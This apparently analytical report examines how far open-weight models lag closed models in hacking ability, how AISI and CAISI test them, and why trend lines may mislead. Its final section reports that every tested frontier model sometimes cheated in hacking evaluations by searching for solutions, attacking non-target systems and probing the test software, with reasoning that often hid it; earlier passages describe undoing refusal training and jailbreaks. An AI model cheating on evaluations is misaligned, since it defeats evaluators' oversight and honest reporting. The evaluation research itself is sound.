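On the narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In *Import AI 465*, Clark read AISI's chart as placing V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5, which would make its lag between five and eight months.

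The lag was longer on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model for hacking even at release. V4 Pro's lag here was therefore more than seven months, longer than AISI's headline figure.

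AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. But the longer lag supports the idea that open models have more trouble with long tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also supports this idea. It reports that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of an attack on CyScenarioBench but did not solve any full challenges.

AISI's comparison also stops before the jump in hacking ability in the spring of 2026. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the gains of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Neither of the open-weight models tested had matched those two by July, so the lag behind them could not be measured, as with D and E in the example.

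The open-weight models were much cheaper to run at advertised prices:

| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token attempt on a range | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| One 100-million-token attempt on a range | Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| Average task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Average task that both models always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

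V4 Pro thus cost about 1/45 as much per solved task as Opus 4.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a far smaller saving when it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model of similar overall ability. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. Much of the saving in AISI's figures therefore comes from choosing an expensive closed model for comparison.

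### American tests of the same models

CAISI estimated in May 2026 that V4 Pro was about eight months behind and performed similarly to GPT-5. It used benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and gave each field equal weight. To combine the results, it adapted item response theory, which testing experts developed for exams:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

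p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When θ equals δ, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI converts ability into a score on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

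In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months older. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's. On three sets of competition maths problems, V4 Pro was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make V4 Pro look weak.

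These results are consistent with developers tuning their models for well-known tests, but scores on the maths problems were also close to the maximum, so those problems could hardly have shown a gap. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that comparing all models on a single set of benchmarks is a mistake, because every benchmark is a product of its era.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2 overall, which puts it about six months behind closed models. In hacking it was similar to Opus 4.6, as AISI also found. Z.ai had placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, no more than two months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index.

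| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag | GLM-5.2's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own assessment | About 2 months | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | No figure | 3.4 months |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI's range, The Last Ones | Over 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | No figure | About 4 months |
| CAISI, all fields | About 8 months | About 6 months |

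Both models look closest to the frontier in their developers' own assessments. In the other rows, estimates of the same model's lag differ by several months, so a change in the estimated lag from one year to the next is weak evidence of a real change unless both estimates come from the same test.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported CAISI's results as evidence that Chinese models were losing ground. Two months later, AISI found that the lag between open-weight and closed models was narrowing. Both can be right, because the lag in months can shrink while the gap in scores grows. For example, if closed models gain 20 points a month and open-weight models are eight months behind, the gap is 160 points. If closed models speed up to 40 points a month and the lag falls to five months, the gap grows to 200 points.

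The two institutes also compared different things. AISI measured only hacking, and CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, not closed with open-weight. Most of the top American models are closed and most of the top Chinese models are open-weight, but some strong Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed.

### Kimi K3 and later models

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model, shortly before Moonshot AI released its weights. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 did not reach arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws tested, while the best closed models did so on about half.

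Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, which it completed in one of ten attempts. It averaged 17 steps, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

Kimi K3's lag on this range can be measured in two ways. It came out just over three months after Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the attack. But its average of 17 steps is closer to the 16 of Opus 4.6, released five months before it, than to Mythos Preview's 22. The three-month lag shows how soon an open-weight model could complete the attack at all, while the five-month lag is a better guide to how far it usually gets.

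Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar lag. Closed models first solved challenges in CyScenarioBench in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so that summer. Irregular found that the remaining gap lay less in basic hacking knowledge than in reliability and efficiency over long operations.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, may explain why Kimi K3 does better on general benchmarks than in hacking. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a training set built from Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. No experiment has tested this explanation. It would not apply to every Chinese model, because CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than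 overall.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had announced in August, was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index. An earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5, had been 5.7 months behind on the hacking time horizons in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Neither the 6-7 month figure nor the 5.7 month figure suggests that the hacking lag kept shrinking after AISI's July estimate, although the three estimates use different tests.

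Lags also vary outside hacking. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a September test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Raschka (2026) gives the newest estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measuring how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

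### Whether testers underestimate open-weight models

Testers may get less out of open-weight models than a determined user would. AISI acknowledged that it probably slightly underestimated their best performance because it had not adapted its set-up to them. Small adjustments can matter; GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on maths when CAISI tested it without a prompt that Z.ai recommended.

CAISI's scores allow a rough estimate of how much better elicitation could shorten the lag. V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5 and 460 points below GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months after GPT-5. The closed frontier therefore gained about 54 points a month. If better elicitation raised an open-weight model's success rate from 50% to 60%, its score would rise by about 70 points, which would shorten the lag by 1.3 months. The effect would be smaller if closed models improved too.

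Token budgets do not seem to explain AISI's result. AISI repeated the comparison on its full suite of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. Technical faults are also unlikely to explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the models on its own servers and first reproduced some of the developers' published scores.

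The objection is stronger for gains made after release, because anyone with the weights can train the model further for hacking and keep improving its scaffold for years. Tests in the first weeks cannot measure those gains, so the lag for a skilled and patient attacker may be shorter than any published figure.

### Why safeguards fail on downloadable models

A developer can monitor use, ban users and make later fixes only while it controls the computers running the model. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy, which its owner can run privately and pass on. As AISI points out, the developer cannot withdraw the model either, so the risk of misuse is permanent.

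Users can also undo refusal training, for example by abliteration, which edits the weights to remove the internal pattern that produces refusals. A more promising defence is to leave harmful material out of the training data, so the model never learns the dangerous skill. The AI Security Institute reported early evidence that this can work, but it was unclear how precisely developers could remove harmful abilities without losing useful ones.

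Testers have seldom needed to remove the models' safeguards. V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks but complied after a few more attempts. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak, but never refused ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks.

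A lag in ability can overstate the protection that closed models provide. CAISI measured what the American models could do with their outer safeguards switched off, but the public versions have those safeguards on. An attacker who cannot get past them may find a weaker open-weight model more useful than the best closed one.

Z.ai tried to give defenders a short head start with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used the time for safety tests with vetted security partners, then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence. The delay added about half a month to a lag of six or seven months.

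GLM-5.3 can do serious damage despite that lag. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users, so an attacker with the same model could exploit such a flaw before users could install an update.

Defenders can use open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped that attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital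 can.

Hardware still limits who can use the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Clark, far too many for an ordinary home computer. Attackers can rent larger machines, but renting costs money and may leave records. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

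## Unnamed models in aggregate compared with reports on one named model

The trends report doesn't name the models in its charts, so readers can't compare its results with CAISI's for the same models. They could do this with AISI's July 2026 measurement of the lag of open-weight models, which named them. The trends report describes how the best score changed over time. Several of AISI's later publications instead describe what a particular model, such as Claude Mythos Preview, can do, which requires different evidence.

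### Trend claims and verdicts

A trend claim describes how fast the best score rose, so it requires testing every model on the same tasks, with the same token budget and type of scaffold. Otherwise, a higher score might reflect easier conditions instead of better models.

A verdict on whether one model crosses a threshold must specify the threshold, the exact version of the model and which safeguards were on. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability if it can either find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

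Test conditions that work for tracking a trend can be unsuitable for assessing a single model. AISI measures hacking time horizons with a token cap and a simple scaffold, which keep models from different years comparable but also lower success rates. A model that succeeds under these limits clearly has the ability, while one that fails may only have run out of tokens. The results can therefore show that a model has reached a capability threshold, but they are weak evidence that it has not.

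Testers should switch a model's safeguards off to learn what it can do, and leave them on to learn what the public can get from it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI's Zero Energy test shows only what the model can do. Even the public safeguards can differ between users, because OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of hacking requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

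### The eight-month trend and the models of April 2026

In December 2025, someone using the eight-month doubling time would have predicted that the leading models of April 2026 would have a 50% time horizon of about 2.2 hours, up from one hour in July 2025. In METR's formula, with β set to 1, a model with that horizon completes an eight-hour task about 21% of the time. Even a doubling time of 4.7 months would have given a horizon of only 3.8 hours and a success rate of 32%.

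Yet in AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved almost all of the tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The eight-month figure could still accurately describe the years before. AISI calls its fitted curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and says its evidence cannot show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

The trend is even less informative about models that aren't in the lead, because a model released on the same day as the leader could be far below the best-so-far line.

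Strong results from two models in April 2026 also don't establish a new trend, because they fit several future growth rates equally well. Suppose the best time horizon that month was eight hours. A year later it would be about 23 hours if growth returned to the eight-month doubling rate, 47 hours at the 4.7-month rate, and 128 hours if it doubled every three months.

AISI's cyber ranges alone cannot fill this gap. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, and GPT-6 Astra later completed the harder Zero Energy, but the time between the two results does not give a growth rate because the models were tested on different networks.

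### What AISI's named reports contain

AISI named models in some publications before the trends report. Its blog lists tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later, both of which AISI ran with its American counterpart. In November 2025, AISI added a study of misaligned behaviour in three Claude models. AISI therefore had no general rule against naming models and chose to leave the names out of the trends report.

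The table compares the trends report with AISI's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview and its December 2026 work on OpenAI's models. AISI published the December work as a blog post and a paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Detail | Trends report | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Not identified; sometimes later than the original release | Named model, but no exact checkpoint | Named models; a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra |
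| Attempts | Usually ten per task | Five per short task, ten per range | 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, 11 for GPT-6 Astra |
| Comparison models | Unnamed | Named, going back to GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Safeguards | Sometimes different from the public version's | Not stated | Cyber safeguards off |
| Threshold | None | None | OpenAI's "Critical" level |

The named reports let readers judge whether a comparison is fair. For example, AISI gave Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten attempts each at The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens, but gave GPT-5.3-Codex only five at that limit, so readers can put less weight on its result. On the short tasks, AISI ran models from GPT-5 onwards five times instead of ten.

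However, a model's name alone does not identify its version. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April, but a newer checkpoint with the same name had completed it by May, so the April failure did not apply to every version of Mythos Preview. AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new model release.

AISI mostly does not reach a verdict on named models. In April it wrote that Mythos Preview was "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had network access, which sets a minimum for the model's ability. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, and did not compare the model with any threshold. In summarising its report on GPT-5.5, AISI called it "one of the strongest models we have tested" on cyber tasks, a ranking that does not show whether the model is dangerous.

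AISI came closest to a verdict in December, when, as Constantin reported, it said the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models met its own "Critical" threshold. AISI's evidence covers only part of OpenAI's threshold. Zero Energy tests whether a model can work out how to attack a network when given a high-level goal, but not whether it can find unknown flaws in many critical systems. It is also debatable whether a network that has no active defenders and is missing updates counts as hardened.

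Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI had at first said only that it could not rule out the "Critical" level. That can justify tighter precautions, but it doesn't show that the model had reached that level. Irregular was more direct about practical danger, concluding that attackers who used GPT-6 Astra could put real systems at meaningful risk.

AISI may have reached firmer conclusions in private. It says in the trends report that it assesses models' chemistry and biology abilities against developers' own risk thresholds, but it gives no results.

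### What anonymity prevents

When the report doesn't name a model, outsiders cannot repeat a test on it. Most of AISI's tasks are private anyway. Researchers could run SWE-bench, a public benchmark that the report also uses, but they wouldn't know which models' scores to compare with AISI's. In its 2023 founding paper for the institute, the UK government complained that outsiders could not verify the tests companies ran on their own models. The institute was meant to provide an independent check, but readers cannot verify its results for unnamed models either.

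Anonymity also prevents comparison with developers' own figures. OpenAI publishes refusal rates for its models by name, but readers cannot check whether a model with a high refusal rate also took AISI's specialists a long time to break. In the trends report's best-known safeguard result, that time rose from ten minutes to over seven hours, but AISI calls the two systems only Model A and Model B. A comparison might have revealed that a developer's tests were too easy or that AISI's methods had a weakness.

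A third drawback is that readers cannot tell whether one company produced the whole best-so-far line. Suppose the leading company's models have an eight-hour time horizon that doubles every five months, while its rivals' best is two hours and doubles every ten months. The line would show a doubling time of five months. If the leader then stopped giving AISI access, the line would stay flat for 20 months while the rivals caught up. A trend produced by several companies would depend less on one company's decisions.

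AISI later checked its 4.7-month estimate by leaving out one model at a time, but this does not address the problem, because the remaining models could still include several from the same developer. In the trends report, AISI could have shown how much each developer contributed without naming any of them, by giving each one a letter and using it in every chart.

Leaving models unnamed harms buyers more immediately. The AI Security Institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. A bank choosing a model for customer service would want to know which systems are easy to jailbreak. The trends report credits OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as examples of the measures behind recent progress, but it doesn't name any of the weak systems, so their developers face no public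 pressure to improve their defences.

Naming a weakly defended system could also help attackers choose a target, which is a good reason to give the developer time to fix a new weakness before publication. That reason is less persuasive when the jailbreak is already widely available, because attackers can find the weak systems by trying it.

### The reasons for leaving out names

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not label models or companies in its Frontier AI Trends Report. The only reason it gives is in the report's notes on data, where it writes that it aims to show broad trends, "not to benchmark or compare specific models or developers".

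AISI and the government have given other reasons for related kinds of caution. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it could not publish all its results. The founding paper mentions intellectual property and competition law. A reader can connect these statements with the models' anonymity, but the trends report does not.

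| Possible reason | Basis | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The report was not meant to compare models | AI Security Institute, in the trends report | Stated |
| A named result could look like an endorsement | Ilott and Leung: "We never endorse the safety of a particular AI model" | Policy stated; link to anonymity inferred |
| Results contain sensitive material | Ilott and Leung, on why AISI cannot publish everything | Stated for withholding results; inferred for names |
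| Companies have commercial secrets | UK government, on obstacles to sharing information between firms | Inferred |
| AISI needs companies' voluntary cooperation | AISI's lack of legal powers over access | Inferred |
| Agreements with developers restrict naming | No public statement in the trends report | Inferred |

AISI's stated reason for not naming models is weaker than it looks. AISI can show a trend without naming models, but it could still do so if it named them. The April report on Mythos Preview includes named models going back to 2022, and the improvement is still easy to see.

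The trends report covers only models released by October 2025, two months before publication, so secrecy about unreleased products cannot explain the missing names either. AISI had used pseudonyms for released models before. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that AISI called five models red, purple, green, blue and yellow in its first published results, and AISI's *Fourth progress report* confirms that those models were publicly available.

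A more plausible explanation is that AISI needs companies' permission to test their models, which gives it a reason to avoid publishing a ranking. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to give the institute a legal basis, which they called critical to its power and independence. Two years later, a parliamentary committee still listed the lack of statutory powers over access as a gap. But this dependence has not stopped AISI from publishing awkward findings about named models. Its 2026 incident report named Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the models that had acted against real people and organisations.

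The terms of AISI's agreements may also help explain why the report doesn't name models, but this is conjecture. The clearest public description of such testing concerns the American institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute, said the institute would give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with its British partners. This describes sharing results privately, which an institute could do while also publishing the models' names.

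Perhaps the best argument for anonymity, though AISI did not make it, is that a score published under a product's name could mislead buyers, because some of the checkpoints AISI tested differed from the public version. AISI could reduce that risk by describing the version it tested, as it partly did in its later reports, but this would be a lot of work for more than 30 models.

### How far later naming answers the objection

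The April 2026 report gave results on non-expert and apprentice hacking tasks for named models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Mythos Preview, all with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. These probably include many of the models that the December trends report charted without names at the same difficulty levels. Readers can now see which companies' models raised the scores on those tasks, and other researchers can test the same models.

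The objection still applies to most of the trends report. The reports on individual closed models that AISI listed between January and late October 2026 cover hacking or unwanted behaviour, not chemistry or biology, so readers can't learn from them which models beat the PhD-level experts, passed 60% on the self-replication tasks or took over seven hours to jailbreak.

AISI's single-model reports are also uneven across companies. Those on closed systems cover Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI announced a deeper partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, but by late October 2026 its blog listed no report devoted to a Google model. AISI has reported results for OpenAI on the Zero Energy range and expects to test other laboratories' models later. Until it publishes results for those models, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's lead on the range reflects better models or the order of testing.

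Buyers assessing safeguards get more help from the rankings by FAR.AI and Gray Swan, which name the models. Those rankings cover newer models and use automated attacks, so readers cannot use them to identify the systems that AISI's specialists broke with basic jailbreaks in 2025.

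## Whether the trend lines measure capability growth

A rising line would show only that test scores rose, even if every point were labelled with the model's name. Better models raise scores, but so do better testing, lucky results and cheating. Other errors make progress look slower than it was.

### Record scores and luck

A best-so-far line never falls, so random error can only push it up. Suppose five models are equally able and would each score 40% if AISI could test them without error. If each measured score has a standard error of five points, and the errors are independent, the highest of the five scores would average about 46%. The highest of ten would average about 48%, and the highest of 30 about 50%. Over 30 such models, the best-so-far line would rise about ten points on average, even though the models were equally able.

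The bias in AISI's charts is probably smaller than that. The models on a chart attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises every score and favors no model. Much of the luck that differs between models comes from random variation between attempts. With ten attempts at each of the 25 apprentice tasks, this variation gives a 40% success rate a standard error of about three percentage points, and the highest score among five equally capable models would average about 44%. Fast progress reduces the bias further, because only the newest one or two models are then likely to set a record.

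AISI could remove most of this bias by giving each record-holder ten fresh attempts per task and plotting only the second result.

The trend line also leaves out declines on individual tasks. Newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, so someone who relies on one of those tasks may see performance fall even as the line rises. The lines for different subjects may also follow different models, so there may be no single model with the latest hacking, biology and self-replication scores.

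### Later checkpoints at earlier dates

AISI dates each model by its first release, even when it tested a later checkpoint, and this can make progress look slower. If the first model on a 30-month chart had a time horizon 50% longer when AISI tested it than at its first release, a true 20-fold rise would look like a 13-fold one, and a true doubling time of about seven months would look like eight.

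The terms of access could have the opposite effect. If AISI tested recent models with fewer safeguards than older ones, fewer refusals would account for some of the rise. AISI mentions in its notes that the models it tested sometimes had different safeguards from the public versions, but it does not discuss the effect on the trend.

### What the error bars cover

AISI's error bars show the standard error across tasks, which can be very large when there are few tasks. For example, if a model solved one of the eight expert hacking tasks on every attempt and never solved the others, its average would be 12.5%. The eight success rates would have a standard deviation of 35.4 percentage points. Dividing that by the square root of eight gives a standard error of 12.5 points, so the error bar would run from zero to 25%.

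The usual 95% range, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, would run from −12% to 37%, but a success rate can't be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that this method usually gives ranges that are too narrow on small tests. They simulated 80,000 sets of results with known true success rates. Even with 100 questions, the 95% ranges contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

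The method fails completely at the extremes. A model that fails all eight expert tasks has a standard error of zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which never extends below zero or above 100% and does not shrink to nothing. If each task counts as simply solved or unsolved, the Wilson interval is:

| Result | AISI's standard error | 95% Wilson interval |
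|---|---|---|
| None of eight tasks solved | 0 points | 0–32% |
| One of eight solved | 12.5 points | 2–47% |
| All of six solved | 0 points | 61–100% |

The last row applies to the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, which solved all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt. Its true success rate on other similar tasks could be well below 100%.

AISI's formula also treats every task as independent. If several tasks rely on the same trick, a model that has learned the trick solves them all, so the test provides less information than the same number of independent tasks would. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on school maths problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score from one draw of problems to the next was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came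 from ten templates with ten variants each. With ten templates, ordinary 95% ranges contained the true score only about half the time.

A standard formula from survey research gives the approximate increase in the error:

√(1 + (V − 1)ρ)

V is the number of tasks from each source, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for tasks that always give the same result. Qiu found a ρ of 0.74 for the maths templates and about 0.04 for SWE-bench problems from the same software project. If AISI's 25 apprentice tasks came in five families of five, a ρ of 0.04 would raise a standard error of 8 points to 8.6, and a ρ of 0.74 would raise it to 16. Outsiders cannot tell which ρ is closer to that of AISI's tasks, because the tasks are private.

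The standard error also does not account for AISI's choice of what to test. AISI wrote its tasks rather than drawing them at random from all the work that hackers do. The standard error estimates how much a score might change with other tasks of the same kind, but a suite with more cryptography tasks and fewer website tasks might give a very different score.

The error bars can be too wide for judging changes over time, however. Suppose an older model solves ten of 25 tasks, and a newer one solves the same ten plus five more. Each score has a standard error of ten points. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the 20-point difference has a standard error of 14 points and could easily be due to chance. But both models attempted the same tasks, so they can be compared task by task. This reduces the standard error to eight points and makes the improvement fairly clear. Outsiders could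 make this comparison only if AISI published results for each task.

### Better models or better testing

The improved scaffold from AISI's two-week experiment added nearly ten percentage points to one model's success rate on hacking tasks. The best score on apprentice tasks rose by at least 41 points between late 2023 and late 2025. If AISI had tested the older models with the old scaffold and the newer ones with the improved one, about a quarter of that rise could have come from the scaffold.

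AISI guards against this in its hacking time horizons by keeping to a simple scaffold, but it does not say that it does so for every chart in the trends report. A later model can also score higher simply because testers have fixed a technical fault. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that a review of 6,390 agent transcripts found refusals and faults in how the agents used their tools.

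The effect of scaffolds was larger in software engineering. The AI Security Institute reports that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the success rate on SWE-bench by "almost 40%" over the leading model in a minimal scaffold. If the success rate with the minimal scaffold were 40%, the best scaffolds would raise it to about 56% if the increase is relative, or about 80% if it is in percentage points.

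By AISI's latest tests, the gap on SWE-bench between models in a minimal scaffold and the best complete agents had narrowed, so scores in the minimal scaffold must have risen faster. Using the same simple scaffold allows a fair comparison between models, but on SWE-bench it exaggerated growth in what people could achieve with the best tools available. AISI could not tell whether the gap narrowed because scaffolds had become less useful, because the best agents were near the maximum score, or because developers had not yet built scaffolds for the newest models.

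*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI staff, provides stronger evidence that the models themselves improved. It compares three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Every model had the same scaffold, instructions and token budgets, and made five attempts at each task under each set of conditions. The newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably, a difference that better scaffolds cannot explain.

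The same study found that scores depend on the rules of the test. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in one of two versions of the test they were told whether each answer was correct. Allowing repeat submissions raised scores on every benchmark, while feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert questions) and SWE-Bench Pro (a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench). If AISI allowed one answer in an early test and several in a later one, scores would rise without any improvement in the models.

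### Token budgets

A fixed token budget prevents one such error but causes another, because newer models gain more from extra tokens and a low cap therefore holds them back more. In mid-2026, AISI found that the hacking trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. At that rate, a time horizon that doubled every five months with the lower budget would double about every three months with the higher one. For the leading models, the larger budget raised the 80% time horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

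The cap can also overstate growth, though this effect is smaller. Some newer models solve the same task with fewer tokens, so a task that an older model could solve only with ten million tokens may now fit within 2.5 million, which looks like a new ability at the lower budget. AISI's comparison includes both effects, and the trend is steeper at 50 million tokens, so the cap understates growth overall.

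The effect of the token budget depends on the task. Raising it from one million to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, but on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. The hacking and software trends are therefore probably more sensitive to the budget than the results on written science questions.

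According to METR (2026), a raw score is an adequate measure of ability if extra spending barely changes it, but the measure must account for spending if extra spending brings large gains. AISI's cyber ranges fall into the second group. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and observed no point at which more computing power stopped helping, so any score on those ranges is a minimum.

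AISI and Irregular have considered using the budget with the lowest cost per success (the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes). A budget that is too small produces few successes, and one that is too large wastes money on attempts that have already gone wrong. But the best budget would differ between models, so a trend line built this way would mix changes in ability with changes in spending. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets across a wide range, which would replace the single trend line with several.

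### Floors and ceilings

Success rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and both limits distort the shape of a trend. The table shows a model that improves steadily. Its odds of success multiply by 2.7 at each step.

| Step | Success rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | |
| 1 | 12% | 7 points |
| 2 | 27% | 15 points |
| 3 | 50% | 23 points |
| 4 | 73% | 23 points |
| 5 | 88% | 15 points |
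| 6 | 95% | 7 points |

On a chart, this steady improvement would appear to speed up and then slow down. The percentage scale could therefore account for part of the apparent acceleration in AISI's apprentice scores after early 2024. The best score rose from just over 10% to 50% by late 2025, a ninefold increase in the odds over nearly two years. It then passed 85% by April 2026, an almost sixfold increase in the odds in about half a year. The second rise is smaller in percentage points, but the odds grew much faster, so the scale does not explain the acceleration in 2026.

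Once models score close to the maximum on a test, the chart no longer shows further improvement. AISI has responded by building harder tests, but a new test's results can be joined to the old trend line only if some models take both tests. Otherwise, a drop from 95% on the old test to 20% on the new one would look like a severe loss of ability. The July 2026 test in which agents acted against real people was a comparison of this kind, between an existing cyber range and a new one.

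### Attempts to cheat

That same month, AISI published the results of a search for cheating in its hacking tests. It counted as cheating any shortcut to the goal that was outside a task's scope or against its rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model in the analysis attempted to cheat some of the time.

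Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported how often each of the five models attempted to cheat in 475 runs. The rates were 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Despite the article's headline, these rates count attempts, most of which may have gained the model nothing. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in any result it has reported.

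If that is right, cheating has not raised the published trend lines. But AISI used another language model to find the attempts and warned that it may have missed some. Asking the models about their cheating did not help much, since their answers described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, because it often did not mention the cheating.

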